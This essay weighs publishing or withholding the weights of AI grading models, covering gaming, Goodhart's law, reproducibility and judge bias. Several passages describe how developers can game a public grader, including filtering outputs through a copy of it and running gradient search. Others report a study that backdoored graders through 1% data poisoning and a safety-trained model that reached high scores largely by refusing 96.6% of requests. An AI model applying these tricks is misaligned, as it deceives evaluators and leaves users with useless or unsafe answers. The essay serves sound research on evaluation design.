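# Whether to publish the weights of models that grade AI

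## What a grader is and what publishing its weights gives away

A grader is an AI model that scores or classifies the outputs of another AI model. Companies use graders to pick good answers during training, and testing bodies use them to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful advice. A grader consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the grader, study it and alter it. Organisations that build graders differ on whether to publish the weights. If the weights are public, outsiders can check the grader and keep using it whatever happens to the company that made it. But the developer of a model being tested can also train, prompt or select that model to score well on the public grader.

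Models grade other models mostly because there are so many answers to grade. *AILuminate* (2025), the technical report on a chatbot safety test from the nonprofit MLCommons, describes an official set of 12,000 prompts, each producing an answer that needs a grade. Human raters usually give the most trustworthy grades, but human grading doesn't scale, and a second panel may not agree with the first. MLCommons therefore has models grade the answers and people check a small share.

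Three kinds of grader are common. A reward model learns from human or AI preferences to score outputs, and developers use the scores to train another model. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba used one called WorldPM-Helpsteer2 to score how helpful answers were, according to its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned (trained further) to grade in words or numbers. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 picks the better of two chatbots' answers to the same question and agrees with human preferences about 80% of the time. A safety classifier sorts text into fixed categories. The Qwen team's Qwen3Guard labels a prompt or an answer safe, controversial or unsafe, and anyone can download it in sizes up to 8 billion parameters (individual weights).

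### The parts of a graded test

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents an LLM judge as a function, $R = P_\theta(X, C)$, where $X$ is the output being judged, $\theta$ is the weights, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples) and $R$ is the verdict. The weights are only one part of the grader, since the same $\theta$ with a different $C$ is in effect a different grader.

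A test has five parts: the questions, the rubric that defines a good or bad answer, the grader prompt that wraps each answer in instructions, the grader's weights, and the pass threshold. The evaluator, whoever runs the grader and reports the scores, can publish or withhold each part separately. MLCommons publishes its rubric, which covers 12 categories of hazard, and its thresholds. A chatbot earns "Excellent" only if at most 0.1% of its answers violate the rubric. MLCommons also publishes a tenth of its 12,000-prompt practice set and provides the full set on request, but keeps the official prompts confidential. Its grader is an ensemble of several models, and it keeps secret both their identity and the rule that combines their verdicts. For practice, the MLCommons *Technical Users* guide offers developers unlimited offline testing with open graders, such as Llama Guard, in place of the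 ensemble.

The Qwen team released the weights and grader prompt for Qwen3Guard, but left users to supply their own questions and set their own threshold.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts auditors' access to an AI system into black-box (queries and outputs only), grey-box (some internal information, such as probabilities) and white-box (weights, gradients and the freedom to fine-tune). The paper is about auditors inspecting a company's product, but the same categories apply when the developer inspects a grader. The access that makes an audit more thorough also makes it easier for the developer to find whatever raises the grader's score.

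At the lowest level of access, the developer submits a model and learns only the final score. A grade on AILuminate's five-step scale carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information, and the developer has to submit a whole model to get it. Separate grades for each hazard add some detail.

Query access lets the developer submit individual outputs and see their scores. The developer can then reword answers that fail and collect enough scores to train an imitation of the grader. But every query still goes through the evaluator, who can log it, charge for it, limit the number of queries, or notice when someone submits many versions of the same answer.

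Some graders return a probability or written reasoning as well as a verdict. If a grader calls two rewordings of an answer "unsafe", the developer can tell which came closer to passing only if it also sees the probabilities, such as 0.98 for one and 0.70 for the other. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a tool for reviewing transcripts of AI tests in which three models each return scores, a confidence from 1 to 10, a written justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. A developer with that output would know which passage to change. Companies sometimes give outsiders this much access to a system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that frontier developers have let outside evaluators view log-probabilities and fine-tune models.

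With the full weights, the developer can run the grader on its own machines as often as it likes, with nobody logging the runs. It can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would move the score, so it can search for high-scoring inputs without relying on trial and error. If it also has the grader prompt and the threshold, it can rehearse the final test exactly, using its own questions if the official ones are secret. It can also use the grader as the reward in a training run. The evaluator can't take this access back. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter grader is a file of about 16 gigabytes, and anyone with a copy can keep using it after the evaluator retires the grader from official use.

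Outsiders can inspect a model without being able to copy it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders run any procedure they want on a system through an interface but can't copy its parameters. How much practical advantage the weights give over plain queries has to be tested, and it depends heavily on what the developer is trying to do.

### Four ways to optimize against a grader

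The simplest way to use a grader is to select among models or answers. A developer can train ten versions of a model and release the one with the highest score, which requires only the final scores. It can also sample several answers to each question and return the one with the best grade. Doing that in a live product means grading every sampled answer, so the developer needs either a copy of the grader or a query service that allows very heavy use.

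A developer can also tune the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. With only query access to the grader, the developer can try a variant, grade a batch of answers, keep the variant if the score goes up, and repeat.

Filtering training data requires grading more text. The developer grades candidate training examples and discards those with low scores, so the model learns from the higher-scoring text. This practice is common and, in some places, official. China's national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists filtering training data and assessing the safety of generated content as two general uses for classification models. Its method for checking a filtered dataset calls for automatic tests on at least 10% of the total volume,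 which for a large training corpus is far more text than a developer could send to somebody else's grader unnoticed.

The last way is to train on the score itself, through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The Qwen team did this with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard as the grader. In the simplest version, an answer earned a reward of 1 if the grader labelled both the answer and the reasoning before it safe, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm needs only these rewards, so query access to the grader would be enough in principle, but in practice it takes many calls. Before training started, the team sampled eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. The roughly 20,400 remaining prompts alone required about 163,000 verdicts.

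So none of the four strictly needs the weights. Gradient-based search for text that moves the score does require them, or an interface that returns gradients. Otherwise, having the weights mainly makes the work cheap, unlimited and private.

### Goodhart's law, contamination and gaming

The general worry about all four has a name. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The usual modern wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind it:

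- In the regressional kind, the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so picking top scorers also picks errors in their favour. A basketball team that drafts on height alone has this problem.
- In the extremal kind, optimization pushes into a range where the measure and the goal no longer go together.
- In the causal kind, the measure and the goal share a cause, and raising one leaves the other alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length: if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better.
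- In the adversarial kind, the model under optimization actively manipulates the measure.

How bad the damage gets depends on the shape of the grader's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works with a minimal model, $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, then

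$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}\, m,$$

where the $\sigma^2$ terms are the two variances. Every extra point of $M$ still brings a fixed fraction of a point of $G$, so optimization disappoints without doing harm. But if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but not rare enough, then among the highest values of $M$ the correlation with $G$ turns negative. A near-perfect score would then be a bad sign. A grader's average accuracy reveals little about which case applies, because the trouble is in the tail.

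For graders, $G$ is true quality, meaning what the grader ought to measure. Researchers estimate it with human raters or a stronger "gold" grader. Over-optimization means pushing the score up past the point where true quality levels off or falls. Researchers measure how far optimization has moved a model's outputs from the original model's with the KL divergence, which averages, over the new model's outputs, the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. Its unit is the nat. A common safeguard is a held-out grader, which the evaluator keeps from the developer and uses only for the final score. A trick, meaning an output or strategy found against one grader, transfers if it also works on another, and a held-out grader helps to the extent that tricks don't transfer.

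People often confuse this problem with contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. MLCommons (2026) explains that even companies with policies against training on test data struggle to keep it out of their datasets, and that the resulting scores reflect memorization. Its remedy is to keep the prompts private and replace them as they go stale, while publishing the methods for doing so. New questions fix contamination but not a known weakness in a fixed grader, because the grader has the same weakness when it grades the new questions. AILuminate's public rubric contains a mild example. Under it, raters accept medical, legal or financial advice that comes with a disclaimer, without considering whether the advice is true. A developer that adds a disclaimer to all such advice will therefore pass even on new questions, without needing the grader's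 weights.

Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the test was for. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls a change gaming if it alters the prediction but not the target, and improvement if it makes the target itself better. The Qwen experiment shows how hard this distinction can be to apply. The team scored the trained model with other graders to avoid rewarding tricks specific to Qwen3Guard. When a much larger Qwen model did the grading, the trained model's rate of safe answers (with step-by-step reasoning switched off) rose from 47.5% to 99.7%. Its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. This is a real and nearly complete improvement if the target is harmlessness, but much of it is gaming if the target is a harmless assistant that people can use. A second version of the reward, which also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals, reached 86.5% safe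 answers with only 5.3% refusals.

### An invented case and the claim

Suppose a government lets companies sell a chatbot only if it passes one safety test. The grader is a fixed safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, and a chatbot fails if the grader labels too few of its answers safe. The evaluator writes new questions for every test and keeps them secret, but publishes the rubric, the grader prompt and the pass mark. The question is whether it should also publish the grader's weights.

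The case is invented, but similar tests and public graders exist. Since November 2025 the Chinese standard has required that at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs be free of 31 listed risks, and it allows classification models as one way to check. It is less exposed than the invented test because it doesn't prescribe a single grader, also requires human checks, and caps refusals of ordinary questions at 5%. *SalamahBench* (2026) uses a public grader of the same size as the invented one, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, to evaluate the safety of Arabic language models. The Qwen team had already used a smaller Qwen3Guard model as a training reward, so this family of public graders has been used both to train and to test models.

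The claim examined here is that publishing the weights would ruin such a test, because developers would optimize against the grader until a pass no longer meant that a model was safe. MLCommons gives a version of this argument as its reason for secrecy, saying that a developer could use the ensemble as a guard model (a filter on its own chatbot's answers) and get a perfect score with a system that is less than perfectly safe. Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers to 10% of questions, and the grader wrongly passes one violating answer in twenty. The developer runs every answer through its own copy of the grader and replaces each one labelled unsafe with a refusal. The official grader is identical, so it finds no violations, but the chatbot still gives violating answers to 0.5% of questions, five times what AILuminate's top grade allows.

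The claim rests on three premises. First, publication must give developers the means, which it does only if they couldn't get nearly as far with queries or a similar grader that is already public. Second, developers must have a motive and act on it. A ban on sales gives them a strong one, though companies also have reasons to want a product that is actually safe. Third, the resulting score must mislead. In the arithmetic above, the filter cut the true violation rate from 10% to 0.5% and hid the remaining violations from the test, giving the chatbot a perfect score. Passing that chatbot would have been right for a regulator that accepted a 1% rate, but wrong for one that required 0.1%.

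## The case for publishing the weights

Publishing a grader's weights could be worth the damage even if some developers would optimize against it. Supporters argue that publication lets outsiders check the grader and rerun old tests, frees everyone from relying on a company whose own models are also being graded, and gives every developer the same access.

Developers built the first open LLM judges for more modest reasons. In 2023 many researchers paid OpenAI to grade answers with GPT-4, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) traces early open judges such as JudgeLM and Prometheus to that cost. The developers of Prometheus also complained that they could not control which version of a company's model they were using. The developers of PandaLM, also from 2023, wanted to avoid sending their data to an outside company.

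Keeman and Keeman (2026) give similar reasons in *aipsy-judge*. The small firm Keido Labs publishes their grader, aipsy-judge-1.0, which assesses how chatbots handle emotional conversations, including ones where a user mentions self-harm. They say they wanted a grader that is independent of companies selling chatbots, stays the same from one test to the next, and can run where the transcripts are kept, so that private conversations stay on site.

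Open graders are no longer much less accurate than closed ones. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) compared judges with human preferences using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 0.17, the same as the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash, and cost $0.25 per thousand verdicts, compared with $0.47 for Gemini. A kappa of 0.17 is low, but the researchers reached only 0.2 when they labelled a sample themselves. In *OSReward* (2026), the best open-weight judges of models that operate computers came just behind the best closed ones. On psychological safety, however, Keeman and Keeman found open models worse than closed ones until they fine-tuned one for the job.

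### Inspection

Outsiders who have the weights can compare a grader's verdicts with human ones and publish its mistakes. The evaluator could do this too, but it has less reason to look for embarrassing results.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) is a good example of what such checks can find. The researchers gave four open models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test, sometimes directly and sometimes using automated attacks meant to get past refusals. Human labellers rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant), and the researchers counted 3 or above as harmful. They compared these labels with the verdicts of four public safety graders: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

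The main comparison used a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On direct requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. On Llama's answers, JailJudge gave a harmful answer a higher score than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, so moving the pass mark wouldn't have fixed its errors. Combining graders didn't help much either, because they tended to fail on the same answers.

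These errors changed which attacks looked effective. An attack called Best-of-N samples up to 10,000 answers to a request and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful, which gives the grader thousands of chances to make a mistake. In one comparison it looked like the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

The near-chance figures apply to an unusually hard set of answers, though. To save effort, the researchers had people label only answers that another grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and people rated 5,205 of those 6,642 answers harmless. Most of the easy cases, such as flat refusals, never reached the labellers. The labellers also counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a grader that checks for usable instructions would disagree with them on those answers.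 The study shows that good accuracy on ordinary answers is little guide to accuracy on answers produced under attack, but it doesn't show that these graders are near chance on ordinary chatbot answers.

Inspection can also show whether a judge follows its own rubric. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to 500 difficult questions. They had each judge score correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. If the judge follows the rubric, the five scores should largely determine the verdict, so they fitted

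$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, and $\epsilon_i$ is whatever is left over. They also fitted a version with squares and interactions and kept the better fit. The five scores left 26.2% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and as much as 90.5% for the open-weight DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. Most pairs of criteria also had correlations above 0.93, so the judges were hardly telling them apart. The benchmark's final ranking hides nearly all of this, because converting the verdicts into Elo ratings (a system borrowed from chess) makes the results look very stable.

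Someone who had read only the published rubric would have a poor idea of how DeepSeek produced its verdicts. Unexplained variance isn't an error rate, though, because a judge could be choosing good answers for sensible reasons that aren't in the rubric.

Feuer and colleagues didn't need the judges' weights, because they studied only the outputs. Two of the four judges were closed, and those two followed the rubric better than the open ones. The study is a strong argument for letting outsiders query a grader, but a much weaker one for publishing its weights.

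### Reproducibility

A company can change or retire a closed grader, and after that nobody can reproduce the old scores. This has already happened on a large scale with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

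Jigsaw retrained its Perspective API from time to time without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 models on a toxicity benchmark. A researcher who compared a new model with an old published score could easily have mistaken Jigsaw's update for an improvement in the model. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop on December 31, 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but nobody will be able to use the service to score new text.

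LLM judges have the same problem. The table shows the judges that popular benchmarks originally used, as listed by Lushtaku and colleagues, and the judges' retirement dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

| Benchmark | Original default judge | End of standard access |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | gpt-4-1106-preview | by October 23, 2026 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | gpt-4-1106-preview | by October 23, 2026 |
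| MT-Bench | gpt-4 | October 23, 2026 |
| m-Arena-Hard v2.0 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | October 23, 2026 |
| m-Arena-Hard v0.1 | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | January 14, 2027 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | gpt-4.1 | January 14, 2027 |

By mid-January, all six will have lost their original default judge, although Arena-Hard v2.0's official leaderboard also uses a Google model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but it announced the January retirements only three months ahead.

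Publishing a grader's weights doesn't stop anyone from updating it. Jigsaw has a reasonable defence for updating its toxicity grader, since slurs and coded language change. A grader frozen in 2017 would give perfectly reproducible scores but miss a lot of newer abuse. With published weights, people can also keep the old version, score the same answers with both, and see how much of a change in scores came from the update.

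A more serious objection is that reproducibility requires a stable version, and the version doesn't have to be public. Jigsaw could have numbered its releases and kept the old ones running. Public weights aren't a complete solution either. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that some calculations on graphics chips vary slightly from run to run, and a rerun also needs the original prompt, settings and software. Public weights do protect researchers against the company losing interest. Jigsaw gave "new challenges" as its reason for closing Perspective, and none of the researchers who depended on the service had a say.

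### Independence

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic own the strongest closed judges, and their chatbots are among the models people most want to grade. This raises a worry about self-preference, where a judge scores its own answers, or those of related models, higher than they deserve.

Some of the measured effects are large. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and then rank one another's answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Every judge did this, including those whose answers came near the bottom.

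Keeman and Keeman had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both write and grade 3,000 replies to users in emotional conversations. Gemini scored its own replies 4.14 out of 5 on average, while the other two judges gave the same replies 3.16, which the paper reports as a premium of 0.99. Part of this premium is general leniency. Going by the judges' overall averages, Gemini also scored the other two companies' replies about 0.56 higher than the other judges did, so roughly 0.43 is specific to its own replies. GPT-5 and Claude graded their own replies slightly harshly. Gemini was most lenient where it mattered most, on replies to users in crisis. It marked 9.7% of these as failures, against 30.8% for Claude, and its scores for crisis handling were 1.89 points higher than a human psychologist's. The last comparison relies on one psychologist, who also helped design the test.

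Other studies have looked for self-preference and not found it. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, reports no strong pattern of it among its closed judges. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored its own output at 0.634, while a Llama judge scored the same output at 0.856. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no effect in any of the three model families it tested, after adjusting for human ratings and the other judges' ratings. In *MMLongCite* (2025), replacing GPT-5.2 with an open Qwen judge barely changed the ranking of models and gave models related to Qwen no consistent advantage.

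Part of the disagreement arises because self-preference is hard to isolate. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that a judge may prefer answers from its own model family because they really are better, and a simple comparison doesn't separate this from bias. The sensible conclusion is that self-preference varies a lot by judge and task, so an evaluator has to measure it for the judge it plans to use.

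A judge can also favour models trained on its own answers, a bias researchers call preference leakage. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) trained two copies of the same Mistral model, one on 10,000 answers written by GPT-4o and the other on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the same questions. GPT-4o and Claude then judged which copy did better on about 800 new questions. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose that copy only 39.1% of the time. The experiment can't show which judge was biased, because it had no human verdicts for comparison. GPT-4o's near-even split might reflect bias towards a worse model, or Claude might have favoured the copy trained on its own answers.

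In Bansal and Maini's experiment, the two judges stand in for the staff of companies that both sell training data and rank models. Scale AI, for example, listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while running a private leaderboard that graded their models. Bansal and Maini say they saw no sign of bias in Scale's rankings. They worry that such a company has a reason to write tests that suit its clients, and that annotators who wrote the training answers will tend to like models that write the same way, even if everybody acts in good faith.

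Publishing the weights doesn't fix any of this by itself. Lushtaku and colleagues note that both open and closed judges prefer their own answers, but that outsiders can audit the bias more easily in open ones. Many open graders, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, also come from companies that sell chatbots. Even aipsy-judge-1.0 is only partly independent. It is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma, and its training scores came partly from the same closed judges that Keeman and Keeman criticise, though they corrected those scores using the psychologist's ratings. A secret grader from a testing body with no models of its own might well be more independent than a public one from Google. The advantage of public weights is that others can run the grader without relying on the company that made it.

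### Equal treatment

Keeping a grader's weights secret can give its developer an advantage over competitors. When a benchmark uses GPT-4 as its judge, OpenAI has the weights, while Anthropic and Google have to pay for queries. OpenAI could train against the judge without any outsider knowing, though that isn't evidence that it ever did. Publishing the weights removes this advantage.

FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that are mostly kept private, is the best-known case of a developer having special access to a test. The research group Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI, but didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Epoch AI then acknowledged that, apart from a held-out set, OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.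 Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but other developers had been competing on the benchmark without knowing about the arrangement.

FrontierMath is an awkward example for the publication argument because a program checks its answers, so there were no grader weights to publish. Earlier disclosure would have dealt with much of the problem. Bansal and Maini propose similar remedies. They want evaluators to declare their financial ties and the people who train models to be kept apart from the people who grade them, as finance firms separate divisions with conflicting interests.

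Publishing the weights also doesn't let everyone use them equally. A large developer can afford to run a public grader millions of times during training, while a university lab might manage a few thousand runs. Publication could therefore replace one company's private advantage with an advantage for every company that has a lot of computing power. That still seems fairer than leaving the advantage with one company, and it has the merit of being publicly known.

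### What inspection can miss

Even with the weights, the main way to learn what a grader does with an answer is to give it the answer, so an inspector who doesn't know what to try may never find a problem. This makes open weights harder to inspect than open source code, though supporters sometimes talk about them as if they were the same. A patient reader of a scoring program would find a line that added a point for one company's answers, but a grader's weights contain no such line.

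Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *BADJUDGE* that someone could deliberately plant a bias in a grader. By altering 1% of a grader's training data, they made it respond to a hidden feature of one party's answers, which tripled that party's score. With full control over which training examples to alter, they raised the score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. When they used the same approach to alter 10% of a toxicity classifier's training data, it labelled toxic prompts as harmless 89% of the time. They designed the attack so that the grader would behave normally on everyone else's answers, so it would probably pass an ordinary accuracy test.

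A secret grader can carry the same planted bias, and fewer people are able to look for it. Open projects do face some extra risks, since they may accept training data from strangers and users may download a tampered copy by mistake. But Tong and colleagues also found a remedy that requires access to the weights. Averaging a corrupted grader's weights with those of another grader removed the bias almost completely and kept the accuracy, and it can be done without first finding the hidden feature. This produces a new grader, however, so an official test would have to adopt it formally before its scores counted.

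### Which benefits need the weights

Measuring a grader's biases mostly doesn't require access to its weights. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) ran the same bias audit on four open-weight judges and three available only through their companies' interfaces. Audits like this need many queries and a version of the grader that doesn't change partway through.

Query access can fall short in practice. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) leaves out closed judges partly because its method needs the probability of every digit from 0 to 9, and companies' interfaces return only some of them. Companies could solve that by returning all ten. The paper also cites the inability to audit a closed model's training data, but publishing the weights wouldn't change that. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar problem with Perspective. Researchers could show that it scored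 harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, but they couldn't trace the cause without knowing who had labelled the training data and how.

Testing a safety grader means sending it harmful text, which can get an auditor's account suspended. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed chatbots partly because companies kept suspending accounts that submitted harmful requests. An auditor with only query access needs a written promise that this won't happen, but publishing the weights removes the risk.

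Rerunning old scores requires a stable version of the grader and someone committed to keeping it. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for continued access to a model after its shutdown date, which might suit a well-funded company but probably not a graduate student checking a 2024 result. In the invented licensing test, the regulator could store the 16-gigabyte grader itself and rerun any disputed score on request, but outsiders would have to trust it to use the right file. There may be good ways to check that, but outsiders with their own copy could rerun the score themselves.

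Independence and equal treatment depend mostly on who controls the grader and who has seen it. A testing body with no models of its own and no developers among its funders could provide both with a closed grader, as long as it let no one else see the grader. Publishing the weights is a simpler way to give equal access, because nobody has to prove that the grader was kept secret.

People need their own copy of the weights to repair a grader, adapt it to another language, or run it on data that can't leave the premises. A hospital that wants to check its chatbot's conversations with patients can't send the transcripts to an outside company, so it needs weights it can download. But it could use any good public grader, not necessarily the one that decides which chatbots may be sold.

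## The case for withholding the weights

People who favour secrecy worry about what developers would do with a grader's weights, though they don't usually deny that outsiders would learn something useful from them. A developer that knows exactly how a test scores its model, and knows that the scoring won't change, can see which improvements raise its score and work only on those. If some of the scoring is secret or random, the developer can't be sure which improvements will count, so it is safer to improve the model broadly.

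In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. Truong, Wang and colleagues apply this argument to AI in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, using models from computer science and economics. They conclude that in most of these models, some secrecy or randomness is a useful defence against gaming, but the answer depends on the assumptions, especially whether developers respond to a test by gaming it or by really improving.

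### Splitting effort between two tasks

Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between two tasks, such as refusing to help with weapons and responding well to users in crisis. Its score on each task is the square root of the effort it spends there, so the first few units help most. If the developer knows that only the first task counts, it spends all 10 units there and scores $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ on the first task and 0 on the second, an average of 1.58.

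Now suppose the evaluator will test only one task and will toss a coin to choose it after the developer has finished. If the developer splits its effort 5/5, it scores $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ whichever task comes up. If it puts all its effort into one task, its expected score is 1.58. So it splits its effort, and users who care about both tasks get a model that averages 2.24. The published score falls from 3.16 to 2.24 even though the model is better overall.

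The advantage of the coin toss depends on diminishing returns. If the score equals the effort, every split has an expected score of 5 and the advantage disappears. If returns increase, so that the score is the square of the effort, putting all the effort into one task has an expected score of 50, while splitting it evenly has an expected score of 25.

The developer also has to be quite uncertain about which task will come up. If it thinks the first task has a 90% chance of coming up, it does best to spend about 9.9 units on it, and the average across both tasks rises only from 1.58 to 1.75.

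The evaluator could also get the 5/5 split more simply, by announcing that both tasks count equally and testing both. Secrecy is useful in this example only because the evaluator can't test everything it cares about. That is often true in AI safety, where an evaluator may not even know what it should test.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study this kind of problem under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier $f$, which accepts ($+1$) or rejects ($-1$) each input. Contestant sees $f$ and can change an input $x$ into another input $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. Its best choice is

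$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \, [f(y) - c(x,y)].$$

In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well and starts counting books when it admits students. Parents respond by filling the attic with books that nobody reads. The school is Jury and the parents are Contestant. In AI testing, the evaluator is Jury and the developer is Contestant. Jury wants its decision to match the truth about the original input, before Contestant changes it. Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, so it makes the change only if it costs less than 2.

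Jury can sometimes publish its rule and still make accurate decisions by allowing for gaming in advance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants have scores from 1 to 100, and those at 50 or above are qualified. Raising a score by one point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. Jury publishes a pass mark of 52. Applicants at 50 and 51 raise their scores to reach it, but an applicant at 49 would gain nothing by doing so, because the three extra points would cost as much as acceptance is worth. Every decision is therefore correct, but some qualified applicants have to bear the cost of raising their scores without becoming any more qualified.

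Hardt and colleagues looked for rules that work even when everyone knows them. They thought secrecy was a fragile defence, since rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. When the cost of a change depends in a simple way on where the applicant starts and ends, they found an efficient method that gets close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, finding even an approximately best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. They accepted that secrecy might sometimes be necessary.

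Raising the pass mark doesn't help if gamers can already get the maximum score. The filtered chatbot described earlier, which replaced every answer its copy of the grader labelled unsafe, got a perfect score, so no pass mark could have caught it. Braverman and Garg give a small example of this problem. Half the applicants are qualified and at level 2, and the other half are unqualified and at level 1. Moving from level 1 to level 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth. Under any fixed rule, either everyone ends up accepted or nobody does, so Jury is right 50% of the time.

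Jury can do better with a lottery. It announces that it will accept everyone at level 2 and toss a coin for everyone at level 1. Moving up now raises an applicant's chance from 50% to 100%, a gain exactly equal to the effort required, so nobody moves. Jury is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the others, giving an accuracy of 75%.

It's hard to imagine a regulator using this lottery, since the regulator would have to license half of the chatbots it could see were unsafe. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical applicants to get the same outcome. Jury would also be tempted to drop the lottery. Once the lottery has persuaded everyone to leave their scores alone, Jury can trust the scores, and it would be more accurate if it rejected everyone at level 1. Braverman and Garg prove that, under their assumptions about costs, every lottery that beats the best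 fixed rule creates some temptation of this kind. If applicants expect Jury to give in, they will go back to gaming their scores.

So an evaluator that wants the benefits of randomness has to commit to it, preferably in public. In this model everyone knows the odds, and only the result of the draw is unknown. That is quite different from keeping the whole grader secret, which Braverman and Garg consider impractical because information leaks over time. They suggest that an evaluator might find it easier to stick to noisier measurements than to a lottery, and they give cases where noise improves accuracy.

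### Hiding how much each measure counts

Economists have studied a milder kind of secrecy, in which everyone knows what the evaluator measures but not how much each measure counts. (Economists call these amounts weights too, but they have nothing to do with the learned numbers inside a model.)

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how some American law schools gamed the rankings in the magazine *U.S. News*, which used a published formula that gave 25% to selectivity and 20% to finding graduates jobs. Some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise their median entrance scores, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates. Critics of hospital targets in England made a suggestion close to Bentham's, that the assessment should be less predictable, like an exam with unseen questions.

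In a model by Ederer and colleagues, an employer pays a worker for performance on two tasks and wants the worker to balance them. The worker finds one task easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If the employer publishes a formula that pays the same rate for both, the worker does only the easier task. The employer could fix this by paying more for the harder task if it knew which one that was. Letting workers choose between formulas doesn't fix it either, because workers differ in which task they find easier, and at least one of the two types will pick a formula that lets them specialise.

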